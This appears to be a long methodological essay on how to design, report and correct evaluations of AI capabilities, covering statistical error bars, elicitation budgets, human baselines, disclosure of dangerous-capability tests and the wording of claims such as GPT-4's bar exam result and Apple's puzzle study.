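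By May 2026 the administration was discussing government review of powerful models before their release. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the change to Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability. (The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to give the government early access to their models. Officials took the danger seriously even though security companies had published results in April that seemed to make Mythos less impressive. If GPT-5 had made them complacent, one alarming model reversed that in less than a year. It is reassuring that officials can change their minds, but they acted only after the dangerous ability existed, so they may not always act in time.

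The change was also limited. In September 2026 the White House and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it was voluntary. Basu (2026) summarizes the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president still preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

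An official can believe that AI is extremely powerful and still oppose regulation, for instance because they want to stay ahead of China. Weak rules are therefore poor evidence that anyone has underestimated the technology, and a study of complacency would have to measure beliefs and actions separately.

### The missing experiment

No known study tracks people who read a correction to see what they then believe about later models and how they act on those beliefs. Such a study would have to separate the effect of the correction from the effect of the hype that preceded it.

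Researchers could randomly assign people to five groups, all reading about the same older model:

- One group reads an accurate account of what the model can do.
- One reads an inflated account and nothing else.
- One reads the inflated account, then a correction that names the model and its date.
- One reads the inflated account, then a correction that says "AI" can't do the task.
- One reads the inflated account, then tries the model and sees it fall short.

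A few weeks later, everyone would read two reports about a newer model, one true and one exaggerated. The researchers would ask people how much they believed each report, then ask them to make a real trade-off, such as dividing a sum of money between testing AI systems and another good cause.

The exaggerated report is included because disbelief is sometimes correct. A useful correction would make people doubt only the exaggerated report, while a harmful one would make them doubt the true report as well. If people who had tried the model became just as dismissive as those who had read a correction, that would be good evidence for the view of Marcus and the other critics that hype is the main problem. If only the correction about "AI" in general made people doubt the true report, the problem would be underclaiming, as Bowman argues, and more careful wording could fix most of it.

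If a correction lowered the share of people who believe the true report from 60% to 55%, the study would need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers could afford to recruit that many members of the public, but could not recruit that many senior officials. With 100 legislative staff in each group, the study could reliably detect only drops of about 20 points or more.

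METR could start with an easier test, since it already hopes to survey the same technical workers again. It could ask whether they remember the 2025 slowdown result and have heard of the update, then compare their estimates of how much AI helps. People who remember the slowdown may differ in other ways, so this wouldn't prove that the result had changed anyone's mind. It would still show how many respondents knew the original result but not the update.

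## Designing and reporting a test that others can re-examine

Like a study of complacency, almost any test of what an AI system can do has to satisfy people who already disagree about the answer. A team can make this easier by settling its main choices before it sees any results, then publishing enough for a skeptic to check its work. As a running example, suppose a hospital wants to know whether a language model can spot dangerous drug combinations in patients' prescriptions.

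### Define the ability and what would count against it

"Understands drug safety" is too vague to test. A better definition is that the model, given a patient's list of medicines, names every pair that a pharmacist would refuse to dispense together. The definition should also state what the test leaves out, such as doses and allergies, so that nobody assumes the score covers them.

Bean and colleagues found that 78% of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure. These figures are approximate, because two reviewers who separately assessed the same 46 papers agreed only moderately. Two of the published figures also contradict each other, since 42.6% of benchmarks reportedly reuse data from earlier benchmarks, but only 38.2% reuse data from either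 earlier benchmarks or human exams.

Reusing old questions can change what a test measures. The AIME contest doesn't allow calculators, for example, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A high score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward numbers.

The team should then decide which scores would show that the model has the ability, which would show that it doesn't, and which would be inconclusive. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, developers should publish these thresholds and state whether they set them before the test (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025). In one of the standard's examples, a multiple-choice test is much easier than real laboratory work. A score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, is therefore strong evidence that a model lacks expert troubleshooting skills, but a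 higher score is only weak evidence that it has them.

Thresholds prevent claims like the one in "Sparks of AGI", which almost no result could have refuted. They also make it harder to claim that a conclusion still stands unchanged after part of the evidence for it has failed, as both sides did over "The Illusion of Thinking".

### Choose several metrics in advance

The hospital could count an answer as correct only if the model finds every dangerous pair, since a pharmacist can't rely on an incomplete list. But all-or-nothing scoring can make gradual improvement look like a sudden jump, as it did with emergent abilities, so the team should also report the share of dangerous pairs that the model finds. It should count false alarms too, because a model that flagged every pair would get perfect scores on both measures. Fort's small models similarly raised false alarms on the repaired FreeBSD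 code.

The answer format can matter as much as the metric. OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test when they had to pick one correct answer per question. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) reports that when the test's makers later required both models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's figures did not show this improvement.

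### Write new questions and check every one

Older questions may be in the training data, so the team should write new prescription lists and then alter them. The right answer should stay the same when the drugs are listed in a different order, and change when a harmless drug replaces one drug in a dangerous pair.

Two pharmacists should then solve every question separately, without seeing the answer key. For puzzles, an ordinary program can do this, and it would have caught the impossible river crossings. If the pharmacists disagree, the team may have to reword the question or drop it. The team should report how many questions it drops, because these are often the hard cases, and a test without them may overstate how well the model would do in a real pharmacy.

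### Fix the elicitation budget

Before the main test, the team should decide how many attempts the model gets, how much it can write, which tools it can use and how long staff will spend improving the prompt. If a model answers a question correctly on 30% of single attempts, it will pass 83% of the time when it gets five independent attempts and any success counts. Both numbers are accurate, but the lower one applies to a pharmacist who asks only once.

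Staff should not tune the prompt on the questions used for the final score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from government AI institutes in nine countries and the European Union, describes this as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, but adds that the absolute number of questions usually matters more than the percentage. With 40 questions, that split would leave only 8 to 12 for the score, which is far too few, so a small team should tune its prompts on a separate set of questions.

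Using one prompt for every model isn't always fair. Graders should score all the answers the same way, but a test of what each model can do may need a different prompt for each one.

Strong elicitation takes a lot of resources, and it never proves that a model can do no better. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which a single technique, such as training a model to use tools, raised its scores enough to rival those of much larger models. A team should therefore report whether the score was still rising when testing stopped. If going from 10 attempts to 20 added eight points, the score is a lower bound and gives little support to a claim that the model lacks the ability.

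### Test people under matched conditions

Only 32% of the benchmarks in Bean's review included a comparison with people. In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 113 human baselines and concluded that the methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and AI reliably. They published a reporting checklist for future studies.

A more recent audit, *HumanVQA* (2026), suggests that documentation is still sparse. It covers 101 reports on benchmarks for models that process images. Of these, 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. Without knowing the limit, a reader can't tell whether people missed a question because they couldn't answer it or because they had to rush.

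When a report compares a model with people, STREAM recommends stating how many people took the test, their qualifications, how the team recruited them, the uncertainty in their average score, and any differences between their test and the model's. Describing them only as "experts" is not enough, because the choice of group can affect the comparison as much as it did for GPT-4 on the bar exam.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on six chemical and biological tests, but not with people. Reed and colleagues added expert scores that other researchers had published. The model scored higher than the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. That is much more alarming than a modest improvement on an older Gemini. But the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, so the comparison on that test favors the model.

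The right test conditions depend on what the hospital wants to know. To compare abilities, it should give the pharmacists and the model the same lists, reference books and number of attempts. To decide whether to use the model, it should let the pharmacists work as they normally do, because that is the alternative to using the model.

### Work out how much luck could change the score

Suppose that the model gets 30 of 40 lists right, or 75%. Another 40 lists would probably have given a slightly different score. For answers that are simply right or wrong, the standard error is:

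standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.75 × 0.25 / 40) ≈ 0.068

Here p is the score and n is the number of questions. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from about 62% to 88%. That range could include both a useful assistant and a dangerous one. The team would need four times as many questions to halve its width. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error beneath every score.

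The formula above is less accurate for small tests and extreme scores. For a model that gets 83 out of 100 questions right, it gives an interval of 76% to 90%, while ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government guide, gives 74% to 89%. ISED's figures match the Wilson interval, which works better for small samples.

When a model never succeeds, the simple formula gives a standard error of zero, which would mean there was no uncertainty at all. If the model fails 20 independent attempts, the team should instead find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with 20 failures:

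(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.14

If a model fails all 20 attempts at a task, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is about 14%, because a model with that rate would fail all 20 about one time in 20. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same limit. Bringing the limit below 1% would take about 300 attempts without a success. Even a low success rate matters for dangerous abilities, because someone with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100.

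These intervals cover only luck. A narrow one is no protection against contamination, a bad prompt or a wrong answer key.

### Count related questions as groups

The calculations above assume that the questions are independent. Suppose instead that the 40 lists come from ten patients, with four lists each. If one patient takes a rare heart drug that the model knows nothing about, it may fail all four of that patient's lists. For equal groups of m questions whose scores have a correlation of r, the standard error grows by a factor of:

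√(1 + (m − 1)r)

With four lists per patient and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is about 1.6, and the interval widens to 54–96%. If the model always got either all or none of a patient's lists right, the hospital would have only ten independent results.

Miller found that the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, was about three times as large once the calculation allowed for the grouping of questions by passage. The test is therefore about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. Repeated answers to one question also form a group. Each percentage in Pi and colleagues' transparent-container table came from 280 answers but only 14 stories, so it is much less certain than a percentage from 280 independent answers.

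### Compare two models on the same questions

Suppose two models take a test of 400 independent lists. The older one gets 300 right (75%) and the newer one gets 320 (80%). If the team treats the scores as unrelated, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.8 to +10.8 points, so the newer model's lead could be luck.

But both models answered the same lists, and some lists are easy or hard for both. A paired test removes this shared variation by looking at where the models differ. Say that only the newer model is right on 30 lists and only the older one is right on 10. The standard error of the difference is then:

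√((share on which they differ − difference²) / n) = √((0.10 − 0.05²) / 400) ≈ 0.016

The interval is now 1.9 to 8.1 points, so the newer model is very probably better, although the two scores haven't changed.

Overlapping intervals therefore don't show that two models are equally good. ISED cautions that scores of 83 and 87 out of 100 may not reflect a real difference, which is right for such a small test. Even if the second model answered correctly every question the first did, plus four more, chance would give all four to one model one time in eight if the models were equally good. On a larger test, readers need the results for each question to judge whether a difference is real, which is a good reason to publish them.

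### Decide how many questions are enough

A team can run the same calculation backward to plan a test. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d between two models, at the usual 5% threshold, it needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / d²

Here v is the variance of the difference between the models' scores on a single question. For right-or-wrong answers, it is roughly the share of questions on which the models differ. If they differ on 10% of the questions, detecting a three-point gap takes about 870 questions.

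Miller calculates in a worked example that a test needs 969 questions, and advises that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. The example seems to contain an error, because its assumptions give v = 1/12, not the 1/9 that Miller uses. The corrected value lowers the number of questions to about 730. But the example also assumes that the tester can see the exact probability each model gives to the right answer. If each model instead answers every question once, its other assumptions put v at about 0.42, and the test needs about 3,600 questions.

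Asking each question several times can take less work than writing thousands more. On a test with 198 questions, taking ten answers per question from each model instead of one lowers the smallest difference between models that the test can reliably detect from about 13 points to about 7. Further repeats help less and less because they don't make the questions more representative.

### Record the set-up and decide what to release

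The team should record the exact version of the model, the date, the settings, the safeguards in place and the company that ran the model. The International Network warns that the same model can have materially different abilities depending on which company runs it. Versions also disappear, as GPT-3.5 did before Pi and colleagues could run their controls on it, and then only the original answers can be re-examined.

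Ideally, the team publishes the questions, the model's answers, the grading rules and the code. If it can release only some of these, the questions and answers are probably the most valuable, because others can use them to try another metric, run a paired test or look for grading mistakes. If a language model did the grading, readers also need to know what instructions it was given and how often it agreed with human graders on a sample.

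Publishing a test's questions makes contamination more likely. ISED argues that testers need to hold back a large proportion of them, because developers can use the released questions to generate similar training data. But outsiders can't find errors in a secret test. Repairs to one benchmark moved DeepSeek-R1 up its ranking, and the researchers could make them only because they could see the questions.

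A team can get some of both benefits by dividing its questions at random, publishing half, and comparing scores on the two halves. A much higher score on the public half suggests contamination. The team can also publish a hash of the secret half, as Anthropic did for unpatched security flaws, to prove later that it didn't change the questions. Alternatively, an independent body can hold the questions. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun testing models on data that their developers can't see, starting with image analysis.

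Fully disclosing a test of dangerous abilities can be unsafe, because a good set of questions and answers about weapons would also work as instructions. STREAM lets developers leave out sensitive details if they show those details to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and include that party's statement in their report. ISED similarly recommends different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies and the developer.

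Secrecy can also hide a weak test. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 covered a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example. Reed and colleagues point out that readers couldn't tell whether the questions required planning or recalling facts, and one question with the dangerous parts removed would have made that clearer. With only 33 questions, a score of 75% would have a margin of error of about 15 points in each direction.

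An outside body's approval means little to readers who don't know what the body checked. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced models but did not release the document or the metrics. If a company announces that its model passed, readers won't know how hard the test was.

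### Whether developers follow the standards

Official guidance grew quickly in 2026. In January NIST asked for comments on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide to running benchmarks. The International Network's guide followed in July. In November NIST asked for comments on another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI. Researchers also have *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, by Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues (2026).

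In the most detailed audit, Reed and colleagues checked OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. At least one report fully met eight of the 23 applicable criteria, and another eight were met only in part. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question, fully describing the elicitation and stating what result would overturn the conclusion.

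All three reports came out before STREAM, so the audit doesn't show that developers ignored the standard. The auditors had helped write it, although they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. Typical practice was probably worse than the audit found, because they picked three of the most detailed reports available. STREAM covers only reporting, so a badly designed test could get full marks if the developer described it honestly.

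More recent evidence is mixed. Evaluation Cards' *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, an online collection of published benchmark results, shows that 78% of the results leave out at least one detail of the set-up, most often the limit on output length, which was central to the Tower of Hanoi dispute. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* credits five leading companies with publishing fuller safety frameworks, but finds that these sometimes lack numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

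### A checklist for authors and reviewers

The last column shows which checks apply equally to claims that a model succeeded and claims that it failed, and where a negative result needs more or less care.

| Check | What can go wrong without it | For negative results |
|---|---|---|
| Define the ability and what the test leaves out | People argue about different meanings of "AGI" | Equally |
| Set the scores that would count for and against the claim before testing | Almost no result could refute "early version of AGI" | Equally |
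| Choose several metrics in advance and report them all | A steady improvement looks like a sudden jump | Equally |
| Use questions newer than the training data | GPT-4 solves old programming problems but not new ones | Less, because contamination usually raises scores |
| Alter the questions and control for added difficulty | A transparent bag also tests knowledge of physics | Equally |
| Confirm that every question has an answer and that it fits the output limit | Models score zero on impossible river crossings | More, because a faulty question looks like a failure |
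| Fix the attempts, tools and prompt work, and tune on separate questions | A bare prompt lowers GPT-4's bar exam score | More, because weak elicitation looks like inability |
| Give a suitable group of people the same questions and conditions | February examinees make GPT-4 look better | Equally |
| Report the number of questions and an interval, allowing for groups and pairs | Readers take "no significant uplift" as "no uplift" | Equally, with the largest effect the data allow |
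| Read a sample of right and wrong answers | Nobody notices that a model declined to list the moves | Equally |
| Name the model version and date, and state how far it was behind the best available | A result for one cheap model becomes a result for "AI" | More, because newer models often succeed |
| Release the questions, answers and grading rules, or name who checked them | Outsiders can't use the version of GPT-4 in "Sparks of AGI" | Equally |
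| Disclose who paid for the test and who sells a rival product | Readers can't allow for a company's interest in the result | Equally |
| Search for earlier work before calling a result new | OpenAI announces old solutions to Erdős problems | Only if the failure is presented as a new finding |

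## Wording a safety-relevant result and correcting it

A team can follow that whole checklist and still mislead people with the one sentence most of them will read. Suppose a newspaper had reported AISI's April 2026 test of Claude Mythos Preview under the headline "AI can now hack companies". The headline combines four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Part of the claim | In this case | What would count against it |
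|---|---|---|
| What the testers observed | The model took over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts | A mistake in the logs or the scoring |
| What ability they infer | It can carry out long attacks on small, weakly defended networks | Failures on other networks of that kind |
| What risk this bears on | Criminals could use it to break into poorly protected companies | Safeguards that stop them, or evidence that they gain little from it |
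| Which model, conditions and date | The April 2026 version, with nobody watching for intruders | A mistake in the description of the set-up, but not a newer model's result |

The statement about risk is usually the weakest, because it depends on what people do as well as on the model. No criminals took part in AISI's test, so that statement needs other evidence.

Critics combine these statements too. Lawsen wrote that models had scored zero on Apple's impossible river puzzles for "correctly recognizing unsolvable problems". He had good evidence that the puzzles were impossible and that an automatic grader marked the answers wrong, but he gave no evidence that any model had recognized the puzzles as impossible.

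One observation can also support different inferences. Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing. They suggest that models may have seen few of the larger river puzzles in training because examples are scarce on the web. Yet they conclude that current models may face "fundamental barriers". More training data might fix a lack of examples but not a fundamental barrier, so a careful report would present both as possible explanations.

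### Rewriting "top 10% on the bar exam"

This claim became stronger in small steps. The researchers' footnote described GPT-4 as "approaching the 90th percentile". OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives "~90th" in a table and puts the score "in the top 10% of test takers" in its text. A score approaching the 90th percentile is just outside the top 10%, so the text was slightly too strong even for the February examinees, the group against which GPT-4 ranked highest.

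Each row below adds one detail to the claim.

| Wording | What the change removes |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on the bar exam | |
| GPT-4 scored 297 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam | A rank among unnamed people, and the idea that GPT-4 sat the real exam |
| … which is around the 60th percentile of first-time examinees, by an outside estimate | The many February examinees who had failed before, and the idea that the percentile is official |
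| … with two of the researchers grading the written half | The idea that official examiners graded it |
| … in March 2023 | The idea that the score describes current models |

The result is still two sentences long: "In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 297 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam, and two of the researchers graded the written half. By an outside estimate, that score is around the 60th percentile of first-time examinees."

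When space is tight, "GPT-4 passes a simulated bar exam" is shorter than the original claim and much safer. Katz and colleagues list pass marks from 260 to 273, depending on the state. GPT-4 could have lost 24 of its 140 points for writing and still met the highest pass mark.

### Rewriting "models cannot reason"

The headline version of Apple's puzzle study needs more corrections. Replacing "models" with "Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1" excludes every system for which the claim has no evidence, including all later ones. Replacing "reason" with "solve the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi" excludes mathematics, diagnosis and everything else people call reasoning.

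"Cannot" should become "almost never did", because the team saw failures under one set of conditions and didn't show that success was impossible. The corrected claim should end with those conditions, which were that the models had to write out all 1,023 moves, without tools, in at most 64,000 tokens. Including them avoids suggesting that the models couldn't have written a program to solve the puzzle, and lets readers check that the answer would have fitted within the token limit.

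The full claim is then "In tests published in June 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 almost never solved the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi when they had to write out all 1,023 moves without tools in at most 64,000 tokens."

Shojaee and colleagues analyzed only answers in the requested format, so they may have excluded some in which a model openly declined to list the moves. Researchers should report in their methods section how many answers they excluded and why.

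Adding "may" to the headline would have been easier, but readers of "AI models may be unable to reason" still wouldn't know what the models failed to do. The longer version helps someone decide whether to let a model run a long procedure unsupervised, because it suggests giving the model tools or checking its work.

### Keeping a safety argument from resting on one number

*State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (Oh, 2026) borrows the breakdown point from statistics. When one model ranks above another on a benchmark with many datasets, the breakdown point is the smallest share of the datasets whose removal would reverse the ranking. If removing one dataset out of 50 is enough, the ranking is fragile.

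An argument can be tested the same way, by removing its most disputed number and checking whether the conclusion still follows. For example, someone who argues that AI models are getting much better at hacking could rely on Mythos's own severity ratings, but those looked less accurate in the later, larger review. The argument is safer if it also uses the results from AISI's simulated networks and the 271 security fixes that Firefox's developers credited to Mythos. This evidence comes from different organizations and could be wrong for different reasons, whereas three news stories that repeat one company's figure would all be wrong if that figure were wrong.

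Sometimes rewording an argument is enough to remove its disputed premise. One argument is that developers should test every new model because "abilities appear suddenly". It loses its premise if a critic rescores the same answers with a smoother metric and the jump disappears.

That critique doesn't refute the claim "We could not predict when this model would pass this threshold." A smooth curve drawn afterward doesn't show that anyone could have forecast the crossing, and the people affected by a dangerous ability care about the threshold, not the shape of the curve. The recommendation to test every model still follows from the claim.

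The better wording can still be wrong. If the team gave its smaller models only 100 questions and scored them all-or-nothing, a critic can reply that a better test would have made the prediction possible. The team should therefore describe what it tried, such as "From the step-by-step accuracy of four smaller models, we forecast a success rate of 10%, and the new model reached 55%." If it never made a forecast, it should write "we did not predict", because "could not" would claim too much.

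### Whether careful claims go unread

Many researchers worry that a careful claim will be ignored. Oh writes that pressure to publish rewards bold claims and puts authors who hedge at a disadvantage. Oh also thinks that even a factual phrase such as "ranks first on this benchmark" may not help much, because readers may take it to mean the model is better in general.

The best evidence on whether exaggeration increases coverage comes from health news, and it is mildly reassuring. Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared the coverage of university press releases with and without three kinds of exaggeration. In each comparison, the exaggerated releases were about seven percentage points more likely to get coverage. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the upper ends of the confidence intervals were gains of 21 to 27 points, so exaggeration may well have helped.

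*Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) studied press releases from leading journals. Releases with exaggerated advice got less news coverage than others (34% against 53%), while those that exaggerated cause and effect got more (66% against 49%), although the second difference could be due to chance. Caveats in a release made caveats in the news much more likely, and there was no clear sign that they reduced coverage.

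These studies can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the research it describes, since exciting findings may be both exaggerated more and covered more. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) therefore used a randomized trial of 312 press releases. For some releases, the researchers suggested changes that matched the strength of the claims to the evidence, or added a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. News outlets covered 55% of the releases whether or not the researchers had set out to match the claims to the evidence. Given the confidence interval, careful claims could have lowered coverage to about 46% or raised it to about 61%.

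The trial found no evidence that careful wording reduces coverage, but it was a weak test and could have missed a modest reduction. Many of the releases in the comparison group were already careful, and press offices rejected 24 of the researchers' 59 suggested changes to claims. Wording may also affect coverage of AI differently, especially when the announcement comes from a company with millions of users.

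An exact claim can be short and unhedged. "Claude 3.7 Sonnet fails the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi" would fit in a headline, and it is exact because it names the model and the task. The token limit and the ban on tools can go in the next sentence, where a reader is much more likely to see them than in an appendix.

### Measuring overstated wording

In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how far a claim's wording goes beyond the evidence in its own paper. They collected 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 papers submitted to two leading AI conferences. Eight language models looked for supporting text, tables and figures in the rest of each paper, then scored each claim from 0 (well supported) to 1 (clearly overstated), with and without the peer reviewers' comments. James and colleagues used these scores to train smaller models to do the same job.

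In one demonstration, they reworded a claim from a paper on how language models represent sentences, without changing the evidence. The version beginning "our observations suggest" scored 0.1, while the one beginning "we formally prove" scored 0.85 because the paper contained experiments but no proof.

The scores are rough. On test papers, the model used in this demonstration differed from the panel's average score by about 0.15, so a gap of 0.1 between two claims means very little. In a small human check, two evaluators each rated 30 claims, and their agreement with the automatic scores was 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

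A bigger limitation is that the tool compares a claim only with the paper it comes from. If the experiment is faulty, as with the impossible river crossings, a claim can match the reported results and still be wrong. The scale also has no score for understatement, so an author who hedged everything would probably do well on it. James and colleagues recommend treating a high score as a reason for a person to look more closely, not as grounds for rejecting a paper.

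Oh's method needs only the published scores. It checks whether the higher-ranked of two models leads by more than a trivial amount, wins on more than 60% of the tasks, and would still lead if up to a fifth of the tasks were removed. Across ten public leaderboards, more than half of the comparisons between top models failed at least one check. The failure rate ranged from 39% on a version of MMLU, where the top two models were 0.08% apart, to 75% on a forecasting benchmark. However, Oh compared every pair of leading models, while a "state-of-the-art" claim concerns only the top model.

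### Good and bad corrections

Lawsen's revised reply to Apple is mostly a good model for a correction. He explains which assumption was wrong, admits that his token figures didn't match his formulas, and keeps the original analysis in an appendix so readers can compare the two. He also traces the bad assumption to a person who had read a draft, since many commenters had blamed the AI that did most of the writing. But he doesn't mention in the paper that he had intended it as satire, and many readers will never see the post, quoted by Kellogg, where he explained this.

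Shojaee and colleagues added an appendix that answers five criticisms and lists the puzzles they removed. Listing the puzzles is much better than removing them quietly, but the explanation for removing the river puzzles is so vague that readers have to work out what was wrong with them. They also kept the title "The Illusion of Thinking" and left "complete accuracy collapse" in the abstract. A clearer note would have been: "We removed the river puzzles with six or more pairs because they cannot be solved with a three-person boat. The models' scores on them are not evidence of failure. The results for three pairs are unaffected."

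Katz and colleagues left the disputed percentile out of their final abstract and included the critique in their reference list. New readers get a sounder claim, but someone who remembers "top 10%" won't learn from the omission that the figure was disputed. A sentence explaining the change would have helped.

Changing a title helps too, because many people read nothing else. Kosinski's plainer title removed the contested inference, and his change log let readers see what had changed. Deleting a post, as Kevin Weil did with his claim about the Erdős problems, stops it from spreading further but doesn't inform people who have already seen it. It is better to post the correction as prominently as the claim and explain what was wrong. Saying nothing is the worst response, because others can keep citing a refuted paper.

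### When a newer model changes the answer

A correction should make clear whether a result was wrong or is only out of date. "Top 10%" would still be a false description of GPT-4's bar exam result even if a future model beat 90% of first-time examinees. Likewise, the critics who found that GPT-4 failed new programming problems were right, even though a later system won a gold medal on such problems.

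Authors who learn of a reversal should add a dated note naming the newer model and stating whether it took the same test under the same conditions and whether it could have trained on the published questions. Apple's team could have written: "In November 2025, a system using GPT-4.1 mini solved the 20-disk puzzle by handling one move per call. We have not tested that model on writing out the whole solution at once." Readers would then know that a system of that kind can do the task, but that it is still unknown whether the model can do it in a single unaided answer.

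Critics should also add a note at the top of the original page when they update a result. People may keep repeating a number long after it has been updated, as with METR's 19% slowdown, and a note there is the best way to reach those who arrive from an old citation.

If a developer has reported that a model can't complete a dangerous task and its successor then completes it, the developer should withdraw any safety assurance based on the old result, even though that result was correct for the earlier model. Nobody can follow every new release, so it helps to include an expiry condition in the original report, such as "This result applies to the April 2026 version. Later models must be tested separately."
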